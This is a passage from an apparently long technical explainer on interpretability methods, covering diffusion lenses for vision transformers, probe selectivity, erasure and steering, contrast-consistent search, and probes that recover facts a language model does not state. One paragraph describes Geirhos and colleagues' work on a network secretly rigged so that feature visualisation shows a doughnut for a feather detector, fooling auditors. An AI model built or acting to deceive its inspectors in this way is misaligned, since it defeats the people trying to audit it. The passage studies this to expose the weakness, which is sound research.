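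Two prompts with coloured objects failed for different reasons. For "A green cat and a blue rocket", each object appeared correctly at some intermediate layer, but the final picture didn't combine them. For "A black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer. Toker and colleagues suggest that the encoder was biased because "black bear" is such a common phrase. The diffusion model's training could also explain the result, since its training images must have included many black bears and few green ones. The lens can't distinguish between these two explanations.

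### Isolating one attention head

With an image encoder, the pictures the lens draws can be compared with the original photograph. In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) used CLIP ViT-bigG/14, a large version of CLIP's image encoder with 48 layers of 16 attention heads each. The image generator Kandinsky 2.2 uses the same encoder, and its diffusion model can turn CLIP's image vectors into pictures. The researchers first applied the plain Diffusion Lens to the residual stream for eight ImageNet photographs. The pictures began to resemble the photographs at around layer 30.

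The plain lens worked badly on individual heads. One head in the last layer gave a recognisable snake, but many others gave similar pictures that had little to do with the photograph. A likely reason is that the diffusion model learned to draw from complete image vectors, whereas one head supplies only a small term in the sum. The Diffusion Steering Lens is designed to make such a term visible:

1. Run the encoder on the photograph and save the chosen head's output, x.
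2. Run it on an image of random noise, the corrupted run, and save the outputs of every head and feed-forward network. Call the chosen head's output in this run x*.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace x* with x* + α(x − x*), where α is 100.
4. In all later heads and feed-forward networks, replace the output with the one saved in the corrupted run.
5. Pass the encoder's final vector to the diffusion model, which draws it in 25 steps.

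Step 4 prevents later components from reacting to the change. Because the residual stream is a sum, its final value must then be

final stream = corrupted final stream + 100 · (x − x*).

The picture thus reflects what the head adds directly to the output. Like the text descriptions of CLIP's heads, it leaves out anything the head contributes by feeding information to later layers.

To see what α does, suppose the corrupted stream ends at (10, 0) and the head's difference x − x* is (0, 1). With α at 1, the total is (10, 1), which is nearly all noise. With α at 100, the total is (10, 100), which the final normalisation turns into about (0.14, 1.41), and this comes almost entirely from the head. This fits the researchers' observation that small values of α gave noisy pictures and values above 10 gave stable ones.

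By the same arithmetic, a second head with a difference of (0, 3) would have a normalised result of (0.05, 1.41), almost identical to the first head's. At α = 100 the picture shows the direction of a head's contribution but hardly anything about its size, so a head that barely affects the encoder's output could produce as clear a picture as one that dominates it.

### Two tests on real photographs

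Takatsuki and colleagues tested whether the pictures reflect what the heads do by removing heads from the ordinary run. In their first test, they measured how similar each head's picture was to the input photograph and how far the encoder's final vector moved when they removed that head. Both measurements used cosine similarity between CLIP vectors. Heads whose pictures looked more like the photograph tended to have larger effects when removed. The relationship was weaker with the plain Diffusion Lens, which they used for comparison.

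The evidence for this is a scatter plot with no correlation coefficient, and removing some heads with very similar pictures had little effect. The researchers attribute these exceptions to other components that compensate for the missing head. The loss of size information at α = 100 might also explain some of them.

In a second, more specific test, the researchers overlaid a flower on the ImageNet photographs and drew a picture for each head. LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model, judged whether the main subject of each picture was clearly a flower. Working backwards from the last layer, they removed every head whose picture met that test and tracked whether the encoder's final vector moved towards its vector for the same photograph without the flower.

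Takatsuki and colleagues compared this with two other ways of choosing heads. The first, a random baseline repeated 50 times, removed the same number of heads from each layer, chosen from those that had received a "no". The second ignored the pictures and selected heads by measuring directly whether removing them brought the final vector closer to the flower-free one. The researchers treat the second method's result as the best achievable. Removing the heads with flower pictures did almost as well and consistently beat the random baseline. Overlays of a clock, a car, a Santa and a fence gave similar results.

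The intervention changed the encoder's output in the direction expected from the pictures, which is evidence that the encoder uses the information they show. Matching the number of heads per layer also rules out the explanation that removing late heads always helps. However, the output was CLIP's image vector, not a language model's answer to a question about the flower. Eight photographs are also too few to show how often the method would work on ordinary scenes with several small objects. The method also needs a diffusion model that can draw from the encoder's vectors, which most encoders lack.

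### Separating the activation from the decoder

Suppose the Diffusion Steering Lens draws a traffic light with its red lamp lit. The head might encode red, or it might encode only "traffic light", and the diffusion model added a lit lamp because most of its training pictures had one. Decoders handle missing information differently. The one that Allakhverdov and colleagues trained minimises the squared error in each pixel, so if red and green were equally likely, its best output would be a muddy average of the two. A diffusion model tends to draw one sharp possibility, so a detail it guessed can look like one the head encoded.

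Drawing the same activation several times from different noise helps to some extent to separate what the activation encodes from what the decoder adds. *Diffusion Lens* used four starting points, and *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025) used three runs for each of 15 photographs when it guided a diffusion model towards the features of a large vision transformer. If a lamp is red in one drawing and green in the next, the colour probably comes from the decoder, but even a lamp that is red every time could reflect a bias in the decoder. A better test would be to retouch the photograph to show a green light and check whether the lamp drawn from the new activation changes too. Even a decoder that matches the features closely can add artefacts, such as the black regions in some of the guided diffusion model's pictures.

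A second concern is that steering by 100 times the natural difference produces activations the encoder would never compute from a photograph. A recognisable picture doesn't remove this concern, because *Readout Representation* found that images rebuilt from the early and middle layers of VGG19, an older classifier, remained faithful even after the researchers substantially disturbed the activations. Takatsuki and colleagues acknowledge that steering may alter the content of a representation and that the decoder can introduce artefacts.

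Feature visualisation, an older technique, adjusts an image to make one unit of a network respond as strongly as possible, and people take the result as a picture of what the unit detects. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a network whose pictures did not show what its units detect in photographs. They gave the image classifier Inception-V1 a small circuit that recognises whether the input is a natural photograph or a visualisation. A unit that detects feathers still responds to them in photographs, but during visualisation the circuit connects it to a doughnut detector, so the picture shows a doughnut. Doing this to the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Auditors who use feature visualisation therefore have to trust whoever built the model.

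Geirhos and colleagues also tested the unmodified Inception-V1. They took the visualisation for a class such as "cat", fed it back into the network, and compared the activations with those of real cat photographs. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored about 0. So the network processes a picture that strongly activates the cat unit largely differently from a photograph of a cat.

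Geirhos and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. A feature visualisation shows the inputs that produce a unit's highest and lowest responses, but infinitely many functions share the same two extremes. Without further knowledge of the network, no way of interpreting the two pictures can guarantee a better prediction of the unit's response to a new image than guessing the midpoint between those extremes. The proof does not cover the Diffusion Steering Lens, which starts from a real photograph's activations, but their advice to use such pictures to form hypotheses, and to confirm those hypotheses by other means, still applies to it. Removing the heads that appeared to show flowers is a confirmation of this kind.

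### Sparse features that can be edited and redrawn

An attention head may contribute several things at once. Sparse autoencoders divide a model's activations more finely, into features that researchers usually interpret by looking at the real images that activate each one most. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with 24,576 features each on patch activations from CLIP and from DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

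Stevens and colleagues found a feature in CLIP that responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. The DINOv2 feature that best matched the Brazil feature also responded to Brazilian images, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most were of lamps. They conclude that training with captions gives CLIP cultural knowledge that purely visual training doesn't supply. Their evidence is a manual comparison of a few features, and an autoencoder can fail to isolate something that the model encodes, so not finding a Brazil feature in DINOv2 is weaker evidence than finding one in CLIP.

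The researchers also use the autoencoder to intervene on the model. They save the rebuilding error, change the strength of one feature, rebuild the activation and add the error back, so that only the chosen feature differs from the original. When they changed features for bird markings, a classifier attached to the encoder changed its species prediction in the expected way. Suppressing "sand" or "grass" in a system that labels every region of an image left the other regions unchanged. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) avoids the separate autoencoder by making CLIP's own representation sparse during training. It reports that the features are similarly interpretable while performance on other tasks stays competitive, and it uses them to steer a vision-language model. However, this method produces a new model and can't explain an existing one.

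Strongly activating images can leave a feature's meaning ambiguous. If a set of birds all have pale tails and are all in flight, the feature could stand for either. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, combine sparse autoencoders with reconstruction to settle such cases. For a feature with strength z and direction w, they change the patch activation to

h + (γ − 1) · z · w,

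where γ = 1 leaves it unchanged, a larger γ strengthens the feature and a smaller one weakens it. A decoder then draws the result. In the bird example, strengthening the feature turned the tail white, which pointed to colour and away from flight.

To test whether the drawings help, the researchers gave an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, different kinds of evidence about a feature. It then had to predict which of two new photographs would activate the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for features of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, on a set of bird photographs and on the more varied ImageNet:

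| Evidence about the feature | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Images that activate it strongly | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Strong images and edited drawings | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Strong and weak images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong images, weak images and edited drawings | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Adding drawings to the strongly and weakly activating images raised accuracy in all eight combinations of encoder and dataset except ImageNet on DINOv3. The gains were at most 1.8 points, much less than those from adding ordinary photographs that barely activate the feature. In all eight combinations, the strongly activating images alone did better than the description that GPT-5.6 Terra had itself written from them.

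Gu and colleagues also checked whether their edits moved the feature they were meant to change. Features of single patches moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. The figure was 87.0% for features of the vector that summarises the whole image, which they changed by adjusting many patch features together. A picture made by editing one patch feature may therefore show a change that doesn't increase the encoder's response for that feature.

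## What a successful probe proves

A probe can supply part of its own result, much as a diffusion model can draw a red lamp that the activation never specified. Researchers fit the probe's weights to labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned from those examples as well as what the model being probed computed. Even if the score does reflect that model's computation, the model may not use the same information when it answers.

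### Information that was already in the input

The argument "All roses are flowers; some flowers fade quickly; so some roses fade quickly" sounds right but is invalid, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. The invalidity follows from the words alone, so a probe that detects it finds nothing new, as with the redness of the lamp.

Information theory makes this precise. Let Z be the right answer ("valid" or "invalid"), x the input and h an activation. The entropy H(Z) measures the uncertainty about Z, which is 1 bit if the two answers are equally likely, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen h. The information h carries about Z is the difference:

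I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

The model computes h from x alone, so the data processing inequality applies:

I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; x).

In a balanced set of such arguments, the text contains the full bit. A layer can preserve that bit or lose some of it, but cannot add to it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) conclude in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from an activation that preserves its whole input.

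A probe's success shows only how easily the information can be extracted. If a linear probe can tell valid arguments from invalid ones, their activations lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary. Like the probe, later layers begin by taking weighted sums of the activations, so they can easily use information in this form, but their output need not depend on it.

The same inequality applies between the last layer and the answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows the information from the final activation R, through the scores S for the possible answers, to the top-scoring answer Ẑ:

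H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ).

It gives an example in which Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability and R equals Z. The output head gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2, which is −2 or −1. The model therefore always picks answer 0 and is wrong half the time, while a probe on R is always right. But the score for answer 1 also determines Z exactly, so the scores have lost no information about Z, and a different cut-off would correct every error. To show that the output head loses information, researchers would have to compare the probe with an equally good decoder of the scores, not just with the model's answers.

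### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe could achieve by memorising. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, using 45 possible tags. They also built a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary received a random tag and kept it wherever it occurred. "Dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. Grammar is no help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then computed

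selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 90% on the real task and 80% on random labels has a selectivity of only 10 points. The activations may still encode parts of speech, but the 90% is weak evidence of it, since this probe is nearly as good at learning arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang found an even starker case when they added a hidden layer, an intermediate step that lets a probe combine the numbers in an activation in more complicated ways:

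| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on real tags. The large hidden layer adds a tenth of a point of accuracy but memorises far more. Dropout, which disables random units during training and was the most popular way to limit a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity. Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. Probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

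Memorisation remains a practical problem with newer models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 probes, and 591 of them placed the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 95% of the time on their training data. On new data, only 165 of those did so at least half the time, and the other 426 did so less than 10% of the time. A researcher who looked only at the training scores would have concluded that the model encoded the answer in all 591 cases.

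*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes an assumption behind control tasks, that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. Its method gives the language model the task as a prompt instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.5% on randomly assigned tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Random tags are easier to learn from activations that clearly identify each word, so selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe.

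*Understanding AI from the Inside* goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the target property, because random labels only test for memorisation. A probe meant to detect red lights might instead detect whether the top lamp is lit. It would still fail on random labels, as a probe that detected colour would, and so could have high selectivity.

### Cues in the text

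Researchers can catch such shortcuts by training a classifier on the input alone and comparing its accuracy with the probe's. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, for the kind of capability a user's request calls for, classified along three axes. The probes got all three right for 94% of ordinary requests. A classifier that only counted words got 83%, so most of the probes' success didn't require the model's activations. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes fell to 60% and the word counter to 39%. The second comparison is better evidence that the activations contain something beyond vocabulary, even though the probes scored much lower.

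A probe's perfect score can prove less than a lower score if the text makes the answer obvious. *Claim Laundering* (2026) tested whether models that control software agents register that an action has failed. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the models' own scores separated failures from successes with a ROC-AUC of only 0.53 to 0.65, while probes reached 1.00. The paper warns against treating this as a sign of sophisticated hidden reasoning, because obvious cues in the text may give the failure away. The phone-screen results are more informative. The descriptions there were longer and failure was implicit, and probes reached 0.77 to 0.80 while a classifier with access only to the text reached 0.59.

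Beating chance is often too easy a standard for a probe. *Before the Choice* (2026) compared a probe with a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's observed choice, but no activations. On a test of planning, the baseline scored 0.195 and the probe scored 0.020. The probe's failure did not show that the model lacked a representation of the options, since the model performed well enough to choose between them. The paper also reports that the first probe design was insensitive to which label belonged to which option. A failed probe is evidence about one decoding method, and a different method might succeed.

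### Erasure and steering as tests of use

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes probing as an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use. Erasure, of which subtracting the red direction was an example, tests whether it does. To remove what a linear probe with weights w detects, they subtract the part of h that lies along w:

erased h = h − (w·h / w·w) · w.

With h = (2, −1) and w = (1.5, 0.5), both w·h and w·w equal 2.5, so the erased activation is (2, −1) − (1.5, 0.5) = (0.5, −1.5). Its product with w is 0. The probe now returns the same probability for every photograph. Other directions may still encode the lamp's colour, so researchers can train a new probe on the erased activations, erase its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing.

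The review describes experiments of this kind on BERT, an early Google language model. Researchers confirmed that BERT encodes whether a noun is singular or plural, then erased this information at different layers and measured how well the model still matched verbs to nouns. A related method, AlterRep, changes the encoded property instead of erasing it. Its results suggest that BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses, such as "that the boy saw", to choose the grammatically correct verb form. According to the review, such studies are preliminary evidence that the model represents grammar, a stronger claim than a probe alone could support.

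Small models trained on artificial tasks make it easier to see differences between what a probe can recover and what the model uses, because researchers know exactly what the right answer depends on. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* examines models trained on sequences of balanced brackets. Probes could recover how deeply nested a bracket was, its distance from others and which open bracket had to close next, but interventions showed that these signals had different causal roles. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* makes the same comparison in vision transformers that count objects, using probes to recover the count and patching to test its effect.

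Information can also affect the output when no available probe detects it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments with function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as naming capitals, when added to its activations. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, these vectors steered the output although researchers could not recover the answer with a two-layer probe, a tuned lens or the logit lens.

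Steering results can be hard to interpret, especially when the push is large. Suppose activations at layer 20 have a length of 100, and photographs of red and green lights differ by 3 along the probe's direction. Adding a vector 40 units long moves the activation more than 13 times as far as a change of colour would. If the answer then changes, the model may normally use colour, or the large push may have disrupted something else. A push of the same length in a random direction helps distinguish these explanations. If it changes as many answers, the steering result is not evidence that the model uses colour in particular.

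If the answer doesn't change, the intervention itself may have failed. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studied whether probes that predict a model's final answer during its written reasoning detect a decision. The researchers steered activations along the direction that most increased the probe's preference for another answer, using a push 0.4 times the activation's length. As a planned check, they also applied the push at the point where the model gives its answer, where it should have had an effect, but it changed none of 400 answers. Under a rule they had set in advance, they treated the whole experiment as uninterpretable and drew no causal conclusion. Without the check, they might have reported that the model did not use the information.

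*Representation Without Control* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from a similar failure. It examined the realization effect, in which people take different risks after a settled loss than after a paper loss. Researchers could read the relevant condition from Gemma's activations but could not use steering to control the model's choices. The paper treats behaviour, decoding and causal control as separate standards of evidence, and leaves open whether the result is specific to Gemma, to this effect or to tasks with numerical answers.

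Even when steering changes a model's output, it may not identify the concept the model uses. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that the directions for validity and plausibility overlap, and that steering towards plausibility changes judgements of validity. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.6, pushing an activation 10 along one also moves it 6 along the other. The overlap can also inflate a probe's score. A validity probe trained mostly on arguments that are either both valid and plausible or neither could do well by detecting plausibility, and would then misclassify the argument about roses.

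### When the probe is right and the answers are near chance

The sharpest gaps between a model's answers and a probe's arise when the model seems unable to do a task that a probe on its activations does almost perfectly. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) report such a gap on causal questions where the evidence in the prompt goes against common sense. A linear probe recovered the answer the evidence supported with about 97% accuracy, while the model's "Yes" or "No" was right only about half the time. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), which evaluates how sensitive probes are to irrelevant features of a text, cites work by Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava on a similar gap between models' behaviour and their representations of logical validity.

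Ding and Zhang distinguish errors where the activations contain no signal from errors where they contain a signal that the answer doesn't reflect. The second kind can occur when a model's default towards one answer is larger than its signal about the question. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested open Qwen models on reasoning problems in different but equivalent wordings. It split the scores for "yes" and "no" into a default that applied to every question in a given wording and a signal that depended on the individual question. For questions about whether one thing was in front of or behind another, the default towards "yes" was 1.58 and the signal was 0.63.

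If the signal adds to the default when the right answer is "yes" and subtracts from it when the answer is "no", the typical margin in favour of "yes" is

1.58 + 0.63 = 2.21 when the answer is "yes", and
1.58 − 0.63 = 0.95 when the answer is "no".

The model would answer "yes" to both. On a balanced set its accuracy would be 50%, even though its scores favour "yes" more strongly when "yes" is right. A probe sets its cut-off using labelled examples, so it could use this difference to answer correctly. Its success would suggest that the model's cut-off is badly placed more than that the model has hidden knowledge. In the same study, when the two wordings produced different answers, replacing late activations with those from the original wording often restored the original answer. This places part of the problem late in the network, but doesn't rule out earlier errors. The experiments cover only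 one model family and small datasets.

Poor answers on a particular test also don't show that models in general cannot do the task. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families judged whether arguments were valid with 81% to 91% accuracy when they answered immediately. All ten models in the study exceeded 89% when they wrote out their reasoning first. A gap measured with immediate yes-or-no answers may therefore shrink when a model reasons before answering.

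### Contrast-consistent search

The probes described so far learn from labels supplied by people, so they can't easily be used on questions where people don't know the answer. In 2022 Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which, without labels, looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false.

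The method turns each question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". Researchers save an activation for each and normalise the two groups separately, so that the probe can't simply detect the final word. They then fit a linear probe p that returns a probability for each text, adjusting it to reduce the average of

(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. With this term alone, the probe could return 0.5 for everything, so the second term encourages confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the terms are 0 and 0.25. The method combines the outputs into one answer by averaging p(yes) with 1 − p(no), which gives 0.85 in the first example.

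Burns and colleagues tested the method on six models and ten sets of questions. It was 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers, and it remained accurate when prompts led the models to answer wrongly. But the training procedure cannot determine which side of the boundary is "true", because a probe that reverses every answer can satisfy both terms equally well.

Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2023 that the problem is more fundamental, because neither term is specific to truth. Take any property that divides questions into two groups, such as whether they end in "banana" or "shed". Let d be 1 for "banana" and 0 for "shed", and let the probe return d for the "Yes" version and 1 − d for the "No" version. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms are zero. The method would then answer "Yes" to every question ending in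 "banana" and "No" to every question ending in "shed".

This proof places no limit on the form of the probe, but the method uses a linear one, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. When they added random words to the prompts, the method often found those words instead of the answers. When the prompts included a character's opinion, it could find the opinion. They concluded that the method recovers whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. Truth may be the most prominent feature in a clean set of questions, which would explain the original results, but a user without labels cannot confirm this.

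In the same year, Levinstein and Herrmann tested contrast-consistent search and an earlier method that trains probes on labelled true and false statements. The probes trained on labels often failed when "not" was added to the kind of sentence they were trained on. Contrast-consistent search could do well on both terms of its loss and still classify statements poorly. A probe that detects truth should also work on simple negations, so these probes had probably learned something that only coincided with truth in their training data, a problem that carries over to lie detectors built from probes.

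### From a probe to a belief

These failures led Herrmann and Levinstein to the four standards for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Their underlying idea is that a model has an internal representation of truth if it tags a sentence as true or false, perhaps with some level of confidence, and uses that tag along with other information to work out its output.

Probes meet the standard of accuracy more often than any other, but accuracy can't show whether a probe has found the model's belief when the probe and the model's answer disagree. If a model has absorbed a popular misconception, a probe for its beliefs should return the misconception. A probe trained on correct answers might return the truth instead, because its training rewarded that. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask for accuracy only where the model ought to be right.

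Contrast-consistent search builds in consistency between a statement and its negation, but coherence requires more. If a probe labels "roses are flowers" and "roses are red" true, it should also label "roses are flowers and roses are red" true. Its labels should stay the same, too, under changes that don't affect the facts. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) train a probe to separate true statements from all others, then change which statements count as true and measure how far the probe's boundary moves. They include statements that are neither true nor false, which a simple true-false division leaves out.

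Some probes that look almost perfect fail on uniformity. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a probe for impossible figures in a source, such as an impossible confidence interval, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.995 within a single subject area, but probes trained in one area and tested in another scored only 0.52 to 0.56. A more flexible probe did no better, although it transferred well enough when the target was sound methodology. Neither probe found a general representation of impossible figures, so the 0.995 is poor evidence that the model has a general belief that the figures are wrong.

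Showing that a model uses the information a probe finds requires interventions such as erasure and steering. A direction that only changes the probability of the word "true" would not meet this standard.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan objects that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Training a model to predict text might likewise reward tracking the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein use the analogy to show only that models could have beliefs. If nothing in a model meets the standards for belief, they think talking about its beliefs would probably not be very useful.

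A different objection comes from accounts of belief, such as behaviourism, that require no internal tag. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such accounts exist, and that belief-desire psychology worked for humans long before anyone could look inside a brain. But their own standards are partly practical, and would exclude a state that worked like a belief if nobody could measure or interpret it. This requirement is reasonable for a detection method but odd for a theory of belief, since a model could then acquire beliefs because someone had built a better probe.

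### A checklist for probing studies

1. **Separate test data.** Are the test questions, photographs or topics really new to the probe? *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) keeps all the activations from one chain of reasoning together, so that no probe is tested on a chain it has learned from.
2. **Baselines.** How well does the same probe learn random labels, and how well does a classifier do with the input alone?
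3. **Transfer.** Does the probe still work after a change of subject, a rewording or an added "not"?
4. **The model's own scores.** Would a decoder of the output scores do as well as the probe? If so, a wrong answer may need only a different cut-off.
5. **Use.** Does erasing the information change the relevant answers more than an equally large random change does, while leaving unrelated answers alone?
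6. **A working intervention.** Is any steering within the range of ordinary activations, and have the researchers shown that their method can change an answer at all?
7. **The claim.** If the study speaks of knowledge or belief, does it test all four standards, or only accuracy?

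## Facts a language model encodes but does not state

Factual questions with known answers suit these checks because researchers can mark both the model's answer and the probe's. They first used such questions to build error detectors. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four small open models answer questions from ten datasets in free text, then trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was right. Earlier probes had mostly read the last token of the question or the response, whereas these read the tokens that state the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Reading those tokens raised the ROC-AUC from 0.71 to 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct on a set of trivia questions. Averaging the model's own scores for the tokens it generated gave 0.60.

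The probes transferred to new datasets only when the tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts, so they don't meet the uniformity requirement that Herrmann and Levinstein set for beliefs. Orgad and colleagues also reported that they could sometimes identify the right answer from the model's activations, even when the model usually got the question wrong. But a probe that flags errors may only be detecting the model's uncertainty, and recognizing "BMW" as a wrong answer doesn't identify the right one.

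### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

To get closer to knowledge of a particular fact, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compare many candidate answers to the same question. They define a model's knowledge of a question, relative to some method of scoring answers, as

K = (right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right-wrong pairs).

This is much like ROC-AUC, but calculated separately for each question. Suppose the question is "Where is the Empire State Building?" and there are three right candidates and four wrong ones, which makes 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The scores here are invented:

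| Candidate | Output probability | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| New York City (right) | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| NYC (right) | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| New York (right) | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Chicago | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| Boston | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| Paris | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| London | 0.02 | 0.1 |

Output probability ranks "New York City" above three wrong answers, "NYC" above two and "New York" above one, so K is 6/12, or 0.5. The probe ranks them above four, four and three wrong answers, respectively, so K is 11/12, or about 0.92, which is 83% higher. Neither method shows what the researchers call full knowledge, which requires K = 1, because both rank "Chicago" above "New York".

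They define a model as having hidden knowledge if a method that uses its activations achieves a clearly higher average K than any method restricted to its output probabilities. They tried three output methods. The first multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens to get the probability that the model produces that answer. The second adjusts this probability for the answer's length. For the third, P(True), they show the model a candidate answer, ask whether it is correct, and measure the probability that the model answers "correct".

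The main study used three open models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families. Its roughly 1,700 questions asked about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, used another language model to grade them, and added the true answer if it was not among them. They trained a linear probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model.

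The probe had a higher K than the best output method for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, but was 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question, the gap was 12.5%. In these results, the gap varied more between models of similar size than it did with scale.

### Right answers that the model never produced

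For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. Gekhman and colleagues also found that 7.2% of questions met stricter criteria: no correct sample, a probability below 1% for the true answer, and a K of 1 from the probe.

One of their examples shows how a right answer can rank so low in the output. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. When the researchers asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58, it gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. It never produced the dataset's answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.980. Only the probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones:

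| Scoring method | Pairs in the right order | K |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| Output probability, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| P(True) | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The probe's actual scores are less impressive, at 0.465 for "Volvo Buses", 0.080 for "Volvo" and 0.065 for "BMW Group". Like ROC-AUC, K depends only on the order of the candidates, so a model can have "full knowledge" even when the probe gives every right answer a low probability. A single labelling error can also move a question into or out of that category.

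With so few candidates, the true answer can rank first by luck. If there are one true answer and five wrong ones, a random ranking puts the true one first one time in six. But the spouse questions had more than 200 wrong candidates on average, so luck should explain few of the cases there.

Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose an answer from the 1,000 samples. Using the probe raised accuracy to 23.7%, from 21.2% when the model took the most probable token at each step. Accuracy reached 32.0% when they added the true answer to the candidates, but this requires already knowing the answer. The probe therefore recovers some extra facts in practice, though far fewer than the average gap in K might suggest.

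### Correcting multiple-choice answers

A multiple-choice prompt already contains the right answer, so the model only has to choose it. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes on the activation at the last position of such prompts. The knowledge probe learned to predict the right option, and the prediction probe learned to predict the option the model would choose. For a question with four options, each probe has four weight vectors, one to score each option. The researchers call the spaces spanned by these two sets of vectors the knowledge subspace and the prediction subspace.

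When the two probes favour different options, the model tends to choose the one favoured by the prediction probe. The researchers' correction, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to the activation h that sets its prediction scores equal to its knowledge scores:

new h = h + W_p (W_pᵀ W_p)⁻¹ (s_k − s_p).

The columns of the matrix W_p are the prediction vectors, and W_pᵀ is W_p with its rows and columns swapped. The lists s_k and s_p hold the knowledge and prediction scores. The inverse, marked ⁻¹, corrects for vectors that overlap or have lengths other than 1.

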